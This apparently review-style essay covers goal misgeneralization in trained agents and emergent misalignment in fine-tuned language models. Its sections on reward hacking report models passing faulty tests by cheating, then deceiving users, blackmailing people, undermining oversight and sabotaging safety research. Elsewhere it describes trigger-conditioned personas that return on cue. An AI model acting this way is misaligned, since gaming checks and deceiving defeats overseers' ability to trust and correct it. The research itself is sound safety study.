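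Their definition is broader than the one Koch's team used, because it covers any learning system, not only those trained on rewards. It also requires that the system could do the intended task in the new situation after a little tuning. In one example, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked sums, each with two unknown letters. In each sum, the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. When they then gave Gopher a sum with no letters, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned that it must ask at least one question before answering.

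*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect from training on rewards. The researchers rewarded a language model for correct answers to multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A, and the model learned to choose A. On questions where A was wrong, its written reasoning could support the right option even though it still answered A.

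These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Whether these agents have goals

One objection is that a network playing a video game has no goal to misgeneralize, only a learned habit that no longer works. Both teams avoid claims about what is inside the network and count a system as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to pursuing one. For Koch's team, this means that assuming the goal helps people predict what the system will do.

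Koch and colleagues also tried to make this measurable. They compared two explanations for a given path through a grid: a fairly efficient agent heading for some square, or a fixed rule that reacts only to whatever is directly ahead. The probability that an agent produced the path was above 99.9% for a path to the target's former location and 7% for a mostly random path. But the researchers had constructed these paths themselves to imitate each kind of failure, so the test shows that the definition can tell the cases apart, not that the CoinRun agent would count as having a goal.

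Another of their results suggests that the CoinRun agent's goal was quite crude. Its network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. "Keep moving right" therefore describes the actor better than "reach the end of the level".

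The best evidence against the objection comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then tested each agent in new mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. The training didn't determine which object an agent should choose, so its choices might have been erratic. They used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct about 90% of the time.

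A consistent ranking can still have a simple cause, such as an attraction to anything shaped like a cross. None of these experiments shows a network comparing plans and picking the one that best serves a goal, and Koch and colleagues say that theirs doesn't. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a machine that does this. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that a trained agent can stay competent in new situations while failing to pursue the intended goal, but much weaker evidence that it would invent new ways of getting what it does pursue, as Yudkowsky's machine does when it starts making molecular smiley-faces.

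### Which goal an agent learns

The definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn. That depends on its inductive bias, and small differences between experiments can matter. Koch's team trained an agent to fetch a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star, favouring colour over shape. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes usually favoured shape.

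Brown and Young propose a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Each colour and shape has a value for the agent, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training the agent to reach an object raises both values until their sum reaches a fixed level.

Suppose the level is 4 and every feature gains value equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and cross a value of 2. If the agent then trains on a red plus sign, that object is already worth 2 because it is red, so red rises only to 3 and plus to 1. The red cross is now worth 5 and the red plus sign 4, so the agent prefers the object it trained on first.

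In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With one set of 57 fitted numbers, the model described 298 agents better than the alternatives the researchers tried, although each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects in sequence. All the agents had the same architecture and operated in small mazes, and the researchers trained each one only once, so it is too early to say whether a similar model would work for larger systems.

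### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why including a few unusual levels in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but 5 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 per maze on average. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can therefore produce a mouse that always goes to the corner.

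In these experiments, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in 1% of them.

They propose choosing the training mazes by *regret*, which is the most reward that any agent could get in a maze minus what this agent gets:

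regret(agent, maze) = best possible reward − agent's reward

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so these mazes soon make up much of its training. If an agent's regret is at most ε in every maze, its average return will be within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

The most advanced version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 in the original supply had its cheese in an unusual place. However, it used the exact maximum reward possible in each maze, which designers of real systems rarely know. When it used estimates instead, it did worse than ordinary training on a harder task with keys and chests. If the original supply contained no unusual mazes, the method worked only when the maze-editing program could create some.

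The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, so it wouldn't help with Hibbard's 2001 design. If the recogniser classifies molecular smiley-faces as smiles, a machine that fills a galaxy with them has very low regret as measured by the recogniser's scores.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already named the two places where the error can lie. Training selects a network by some criterion, which they call the *base objective*. For an agent trained on rewards, this is usually the total reward it can expect. Sometimes the resulting network is itself an optimiser that searches by its own criterion, which they call the *mesa-objective*.

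*Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. In one example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

In the smiling-faces argument, the machine maximises the recogniser's score, but the score is wrong, which is a failure of outer alignment. The CoinRun agent had the right reward but pursued something else, which resembles a failure of inner alignment. In the strict 2019 sense, inner alignment concerns only networks that search, and nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent does. Shah and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any mismatch between the objective designers used and the one that best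 describes the system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats badly specified goals and misgeneralized goals as separate causes of misalignment, and uses the coin as its example of a misgeneralized goal.

| | Smiling-faces argument (2008) | Goal misgeneralization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training feedback | Correct labels that fit several categories | Correct rewards or other feedback that fit several goals |
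| What selects among them | The recogniser's inductive bias | The agent's inductive bias |
| Where the error lies | In the learned score that the machine maximises | In what the trained agent pursues |
| Score when it fails | Very high | Low |
| Why it behaves well at first | It can't yet make anything cheaper than real smiles, or it expects people to stop it | Both goals call for the same behaviour |
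| What exposes the error | Its own growing power | Any situation where the goals differ |
| Effect of a perfect reward | Prevents the failure | May not prevent it |

The last row shows the clearest difference. If Hibbard's engineers had a perfect judge of human happiness and connected it to Yudkowsky's maximiser, the machine would have no reason to make molecular smiley-faces. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, already had a perfect reward and still learned the wrong goal.

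Hibbard proposed reinforcement, so his machine could suffer from both problems. Suppose the recogniser is perfect, but during training the machine makes people happy only by telling jokes. It might learn to pursue joke-telling itself, and tell jokes even at a funeral. The recogniser would give it a very low score, but that would help only if somebody was still using the scores to train it. *Magical Categories* does not discuss this possibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that designers can specify a goal badly and the system can then misgeneralize it as well.

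### When the reward is itself learned

The difference is less clear because the smile recogniser is also a trained system, and it learned the wrong rule even though all its labels were correct. Shah and colleagues include classifiers in their definition of goal misgeneralization and list the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves as an example.

They also describe an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice's weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, so she dislikes all three. The assistant looks for weights that explain her choices, and happens to find +1, −5 and +2. The first three rows of the table show one choice it learned from, and the last two are an added example of a choice it might face later.

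| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Later: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

In training, Alice and the assistant agree on the best flight because it is the only non-stop one. Later, when two non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

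As in the 2008 argument, the system in this example learns a score from correct examples and then picks whatever maximises it. Shah and colleagues call the mistake goal misgeneralization because they treat the learned score and the search as one system, trained on Alice's choices. If you treat only the search as the system and the learned score as its reward, the same mistake counts as a wrongly specified reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also treats the learned score as part of the system. It describes a system that plans with a biased reward model, and warns that predicting the effects of its actions better could make it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

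It is more natural to treat the recogniser in Hibbard's 2001 design as the machine's reward, because the engineers train it first and then build it into a different machine. But this classification is partly a matter of convention, and changing it doesn't change what went wrong in the learning.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an example that is hard to classify as either goal misgeneralization or the failure in the 2008 argument. Engineers train an agent to say whether computer code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The agent may learn to judge the code, or it may learn to predict what the engineers would say about it. Both rules score perfectly until the engineers make a mistake. Hibbard's labels also fit both the intended rule and an unintended one.

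### How much the 2008 texts anticipated

In June 2006 Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. This is close to the later distinction between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal. Hibbard thought that the tank network in the army story was a failure of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) reversed the story in his reply, an email titled *Two draft papers*. Somebody who wanted to detect cloudy days could give the same photographs to a slightly different learning algorithm and find to their dismay that it had learned to detect tanks. Each network would have done well on the photographs, and whether it had failed would depend on what its owner wanted. Fifteen years later, the example of the coin and the end of the level illustrated the same point.

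The 2008 texts have no account of how a trained agent could form a goal that differs from its reward. In *Magical Categories*, the machine gets its goal from the classifier. The remark about tiny smiley faces in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* comes closer, because the AI there "may acquire" its goal through its own training. But the remark is one sentence in a list of examples, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how this would happen.

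Later researchers mostly trace the idea to other sources. In the final version of their paper, Koch and colleagues name the 2019 work on learned optimisation as a forerunner and date informal discussion of the problem to at least 2016. They cite two pieces from that year, one by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and one by Yudkowsky on what he called "optimization daemons". They cite neither of Yudkowsky's 2008 texts, and Shah and colleagues cite nothing by him.

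According to Hubinger and colleagues, the talk of daemons grew out of discussions about human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced want things like food, friendship and love, and some decide not to have children. Evolution is a better model for an inner failure than the smile recogniser is, because people developed their own desires even though selection only ever rewarded reproduction.

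Yudkowsky's institute supported the research for the 2019 paper, so he and his colleagues helped develop the later idea, though apparently not by extending the smiling-faces argument. The 2008 argument shares with goal misgeneralization the claims that correct feedback can fit several targets and that intelligence alone won't select the intended one, but it doesn't include the later claim that a system can have the right reward and still learn a different goal.

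## What language models infer from narrow training examples

Many of the networks described so far had to form their concepts from the same examples that showed them what to do. A language model starts with *pretraining* on an enormous amount of human writing, so it has something like the concepts of a lie, a joke and a villain before anyone shows it how to behave. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. If Shane Legg was right about broadly trained machines, these examples only have to select a concept the model already has. It is hard to predict which one they will select. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that the results have repeatedly surprised researchers.

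### Insecure code, and the same code on request

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each training answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But on questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

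*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected because they brought out interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One model trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned.

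The second control rules out the simplest explanation, that writing flawed code damages a model. Both models learned to produce the same code, but the code implied different things about whoever wrote it. A helpful assistant will write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it, but an assistant that slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Let r be how many times likelier an answer is to come from a malicious assistant than from a helpful one. Then, treating the examples as independent,

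odds of malice after n examples = odds before × rⁿ

Suppose the odds start at a million to one against malice, and each example with an unrequested flaw doubles the odds of malice (r = 2). After 20 examples, rⁿ is about 1.05 million and the odds are roughly even. If the user requested the flaw, r is about 1, and 6,000 examples barely change the odds. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

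Framing has a similar effect without any fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that placed the same eight pieces of bad financial advice in a model's prompt, either as demonstrations of how an assistant answers or as documents. After the demonstrations, 32.4% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% after the documents. With bad sports advice, the rates were 33.8% and 1.0%.

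### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect wasn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned the model on either correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

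They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

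Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the training set more probable, but that character also has bad ideas about money and power. Two other results fit this account. The effect appeared even when they trained a reasoning model only with rewards for incorrect answers, which carry far less information than written examples. Some of the resulting models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

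Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four publicly downloadable models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by wearing away a model's safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

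A stronger challenge to the persona account comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For 12 combinations of model and training set, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples in the model's internal representations *before* fine-tuning. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. (The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions at the best-performing layer, so it would be weaker for single questions.)

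Li and colleagues also converted training sets from advice to code or from code to advice without changing their content. This alone cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The results are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which the model takes on a bad character mainly in conversations that resemble its training. If it took on that character in every conversation, the format and the distance from the training data should not matter this much.

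### Harmless facts that point to someone

Even harmless training examples can make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about taste in art, music and literature, paired with unpopular answers such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

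In another late-2025 experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, and the other 3,000 training examples were ordinary. The model normally still called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and asked such models for their name in that format, 31% of the answers were "Hitler".

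Millions of people like Wagner, but very few fit all 90 answers. In one sense, the model generalised well, since it found the one description that explained many weak clues together. But it then applied that description to matters the clues didn't cover.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a similar case in Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model. After being trained only to match numbers with German names of cities, such as "Danzig" for the Polish city of Gdańsk, the model brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted.

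### Learning to cheat

Developers don't usually train models on deliberately bad answers, but they can reward bad behaviour by accident. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as making a faulty program pass its tests. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in coding tasks could become misaligned more broadly. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

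Unlike the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct, the model here is rewarded for the wrong behaviour, and it learns something broader than that behaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that returned exactly the outputs the tests required. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end, and it also became more willing to deceive users, blackmail people or frame a colleague. As a control, they trained models on the same problems with the loopholes in the tests fixed. These models didn't learn to cheat and were less misaligned.

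Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in 2025. Models that cheated on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but scored 0% on the main test of broad misalignment. How broadly such training changes behaviour evidently varies between models and tasks.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny got the same result with a prompt that described cheating as "aligned behavior in this case". However, in another replication, Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method.

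This method, called *inoculation prompting*, extends the educational control to other kinds of training. Tan and colleagues demonstrated it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary prompts, a model trained on these answers picked up both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still used capitals.

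Tan and colleagues then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the models were much less misaligned when the researchers tested them without that line. For the insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in code also reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The researchers suggest that the right prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. In the calculation above, this brings r close to 1.

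Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher made it rely less on the shortcut once the instruction was removed. Telling it to rate reviews higher if they mentioned an irrelevant concept worked much worse. The exact wording can also matter a great deal. In a task that taught models to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

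Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating by training it, before the coding tasks, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. They suspect that the documents weren't enough to break an association between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining.

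### Lessons that return with the right cue

After one of these repairs, a model can pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the format of the insecure code, 22.3% were misaligned.

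The educational control has the same weakness in at least one model. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. In GPT-4o, the effect was only 0.3%.

Inoculation prompts can also become cues. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that prompt, even in the unusual format, but did so almost every time with it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the identity back in a substantial share of answers.

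Further training on good examples has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce misalignment in their GPT-4o model to 0.1% on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful conversations, but still found a misalignment rate of 0.41% when the prompt resembled the insecure code, about ten times the rate without that resemblance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that such training seemed to repair a model instantly, but attributes this largely to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers.

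### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each on both secure and insecure code from two random seeds. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. Only two models met this standard with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

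Newer models aren't necessarily more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models across several training sets. Of the two newest, Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no change and the other changed little, but age didn't reliably predict susceptibility among the remaining six.

The spread may also be fairly regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly models showed a trained character within the training subject and outside it. Results for models of different families and sizes fell close to the same curve. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along this curve, so reducing the spread this way also reduced learning of the intended task. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers reduced the spread while keeping most of the learning.

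Emergent misalignment is real, but the failures to replicate it are evidence that training on narrow bad data doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. Those failures don't explain why it happens in GPT-4o.

### A category that is too wide but still human

These experiments support the first two premises of the smiling-faces argument. The insecure code fitted both "write flawed code" and "be the kind of character who would do this to someone", and the second was part of what some models learned. The training data contained no labelled opinions about Nazis, so it didn't rule any out. Before publishing, Betley's team showed a list of possible results to researchers who didn't know which were real, and these researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. If people can't predict which category a model will learn, they will have difficulty choosing examples that exclude the wrong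 one.

But "villain" is a category that people recognise, and a model that has learned it from flawed code has made roughly the inference a person might make about a programmer who secretly sabotages customers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in a December 2025 talk that evolution could not make genetic fitness the goal of the animals it shaped, because they had no concept of it. Language models do have human concepts of good and bad, and training can draw on them. Carlsmith still thought it plausible that the models' motives would turn out strange in some situations.

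Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted the insecure-code result. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *On Emergent Misalignment*, he called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that good qualities, including the ability to write secure code, had become linked inside the model. Changing one would then change the others. He didn't expect this to last in a superintelligence, which he thought would separate its abilities from its preferences. Alex Turner saw the result as bad news, because he had already expected models to generalise well and this was a surprising way for them to generalise badly.

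I think the result is more encouraging about learning human concepts than about controlling where they apply. *Magical Categories* gave little reason to expect that a wrong category would be as familiar as "villain", or that one general sentence in the training prompts could largely prevent a model from learning it. But a model can learn a familiar behaviour and still apply it under odd conditions. A rule such as "well-behaved, except when the answer is a Python string" is closer to Goodman's grue than to any human idea of character.

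The tests are also biased towards finding concepts that humans recognise. Researchers asked questions that invite villainous answers and had other language models score how harmful the answers were, so they could have missed a change that humans have no name for. The experiments sampled the models' ordinary answers, as one samples portraits from a face generator. None searched for the outcome that a fine-tuned model would rate highest, which is where Yudkowsky expected the molecular smiley-faces.

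## How closely language models' concepts match human ones

A language model can share the human concept of a villain and still classify some borderline characters in ways no person would. Researchers comparing models with people have found good agreement on everyday objects, but less consistent agreement on moral questions where people hesitate or disagree and on questions selected because models get them wrong.

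### Everyday objects

Du, Fu and colleagues gave two models a test that 12,340 people had already taken (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Each question presents three objects and asks which is the odd one out. The people as a group and each model answered about 4.7 million questions, covering 1,854 objects. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision received photographs.

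The researchers used each set of answers to work out 66 numbers for every object, with similar numbers for objects that the people or model treated as alike. They then took 1,112 objects from 18 familiar categories, which the questions had never mentioned, and checked whether each object's numbers were closest to the average for its own category. This was true of 87.1% of objects using the human answers, 83.4% using GPT-3.5's and 78.3% using Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance.

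People and models differed most in how they used appearance. People sometimes grouped things because they were red, white or tube-shaped, but GPT-3.5 in particular did not. It grouped things by what they are for, and separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks.

Most of these objects are clear members of their categories, but an argument about smiley-faces needs evidence about less clear cases. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) uses data on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology experiments, in which people rated how good an example each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a very typical bird, and a dress is more typical clothing than a sticking plaster.

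The researchers grouped these words into clusters based on the lists of numbers that represent them in more than 40 models. The clusters' agreement with the human categories was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. If a model's representation of "robin" is closer to "bird" than its representation of "penguin" is, the model in effect treats the robin as the more typical bird. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

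That result probably understates what the models know. BERT, with 340 million parameters, matched or beat models 100 times its size at sorting the words into categories, and word lists from before modern language models did nearly as well. A model that can explain the anatomy of a penguin knows more than BERT, which dates from 2018, so a measure that scores it no higher is missing something. Du and colleagues found that the method of testing can greatly affect the result. For one model that handles pictures and text, the correlation with human similarity judgements was 0.70 when they asked it questions and 0.42 when they measured distances between its representations. For a text-only model, the two methods gave similar correlations (0.51 and 0.49).

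*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study in Italian, tested typicality by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, one naming a common example of a concept and the other a rare one. Models assigned the typical example a higher probability more reliably when people's answers separated the two clearly than when they were close. This would be expected if models have roughly the human ordering with some noise.

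Language models' concepts of emotions, such as happiness, seem to match human ones relatively well. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on qualities that don't depend on the senses, but less close on how things feel, smell or move. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, partly because it had also trained on pictures. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that vision models organise what they see differently from people, but that training them to match human judgements narrows the gap and makes them more robust.

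### Moral judgements and the reasons behind them

Moral concepts are a harder test, because two people can know all the facts of a case and still judge it differently. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) had people and models judge 500 moral cases and give their reasons. The models' verdicts often matched those of most people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists.

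The comparison with ethicists is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the models judge better, because people were rating how good the advice seemed. A model that had only learned what people approve of could get the same ratings as a wise one.

Machidon and Centa Strahovnik also compared the reasons given for the verdicts. Even when a model reached the same verdict as most people, it gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, desert and keeping promises. These differences could lead to disagreement on cases outside the 500. Suppose one judge rejects a drug-induced smile because the drug is harmful, and another because the person never agreed to take it. They will agree about most drugs but disagree about a harmless one that somebody secretly adds to the water supply. The evidence is indirect, since the reasons that a person or a model writes down may not be what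 produced the verdict.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar pattern using a single story. A physician discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the physician's character across these versions in the same order as two groups of people, 867 in all. But the models rated the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

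Some models also seem to confuse moral value with grammatical value, according to *Value Entanglement* (2026), which had models rate sentences separately for each. A person can recognise that a sentence about a murder is grammatical and still judge the murder to be wrong.

### When people are unsure

Models tend to be too definite where people are divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 comparison with the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models generally preferred the same outcomes as people, but where people's answers varied, the models gave almost the same answer every time. If 60% of people would spare one group and a model always spares it, the model agrees with the majority, but its answers don't show that 40% disagreed. Designers need that information if they want a machine to leave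 open questions open.

The way a model is tested can also hide its uncertainty. Researchers often have one language model grade another's answers, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that these graders record hedged answers and refusals to choose as definite verdicts.

The same study found that a model's moral stance could depend on whether the question contained a negation, even if other rewordings had no effect. Whether someone ought to report a colleague shouldn't depend on whether the question proposes reporting or not reporting. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and found that small edits to the text had little effect. Telling the story from another person's point of view changed whom the models blamed, as did changing how the question asked for a verdict, such as whether the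 explanation came first.

Most of the unstable verdicts were on dilemmas that were already borderline, which makes the finding less alarming. People also waver on such cases, and a model whose verdicts changed only there would have the boundary in about the right place. The effect of emotional content is harder to excuse. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional content to questions about whether a person's claim was reasonable, and in up to 20% of pairs the unreasonable claim then ranked above the reasonable one. Larger models were less affected.

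### Whose judgements the models learned

How closely a model's concepts match human ones depends on which people the researchers asked. Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts, learned from 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models also match human moral judgements well in some languages and poorly in others.

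*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, 2026) gives examples from a 2021 version of GPT-3, from before developers did much to shape such models' behaviour. Asked only to summarise texts from various countries, the model presented Australia's gun laws as a threat to liberty, Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice. Its summaries better preserved the values in United Nations documents, whose wording many countries had negotiated. The model is long obsolete, but its summaries show what pretraining alone can do.

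A model that reads Australian gun law as an American would is making a human mistake, unlike one that counts a molecule as a smile, but it still misses the intended concept if its designer is Australian. Researchers have often been vague about the intended concept. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on people's preferences as a stand-in.

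### Consistency across close variants

A model can match people on average and still have a boundary that no person has. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), for example, people and models assessed someone who had made a statistical judgement about a stranger, in three versions of a story involving different professions. The table shows how often they endorsed the judgement.

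| | Butcher | Construction worker | Firefighter | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 36% | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Claude | 0% | 1% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 44% | 0% | 16% |

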